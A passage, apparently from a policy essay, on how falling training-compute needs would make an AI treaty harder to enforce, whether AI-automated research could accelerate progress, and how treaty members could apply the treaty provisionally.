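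The treaty would also become harder to enforce as training needed less compute. If the compute required fell tenfold each year, a model that takes 1.1 million H100-equivalents to train today would take only 110 after four years. A university or a criminal group could afford that many, and inspectors would struggle to find the chips. If it fell threefold each year, the model would still take more than 13,000. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has not faced this problem to the same degree, because enriching uranium still requires specialised equipment.

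### If AI research speeds itself up

The opposing view is that the leading laboratories may secure a lasting lead before other states catch up. Their models already help with research, and laboratories with more compute can run more copies. Epoch AI suggests that this could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

Whether the process would accelerate depends on how much progress each unit of research brings. Let E be all the research effort so far, and suppose that the efficiency of training methods is proportional to Eʳ. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the amount of research done each year would rise in proportion to that efficiency, so the yearly growth rate of E would be proportional to Eʳ⁻¹. As research accumulated, the growth rate would rise if r were above 1 and fall if r were below 1.

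Ho reports that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Most assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, and Ho's tenfold estimate would raise them considerably. But much of the measured improvement may have come from using known methods in ever larger training runs, which researchers can't repeat without more chips. On balance, Ho considers runaway progress less likely than before but still possible. If AI systems took over AI research, Ho estimates about a 15 per cent chance that efficiency would rise 100,000-fold within a year.

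Coordination may be another limit. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that millions of AI researchers might still make slow progress if they could not divide up their work and combine the results. In a study of OpenAI's programming tool Codex, also on the list, the share of working days on which contributors completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2 to 8 per cent in a year. The rise suggests that AI is helping, but the figure measures programming output rather than discoveries.

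A treaty without the United States and China would have little effect on an acceleration in California that began before 2030. Its members could do more in that case by withholding chips or helping to broker an agreement between the two countries. They could also shorten the usual delay, since Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Governments that expect capability to spread slowly would still lose little by applying the treaty provisionally, because most of them have no frontier training runs to stop.
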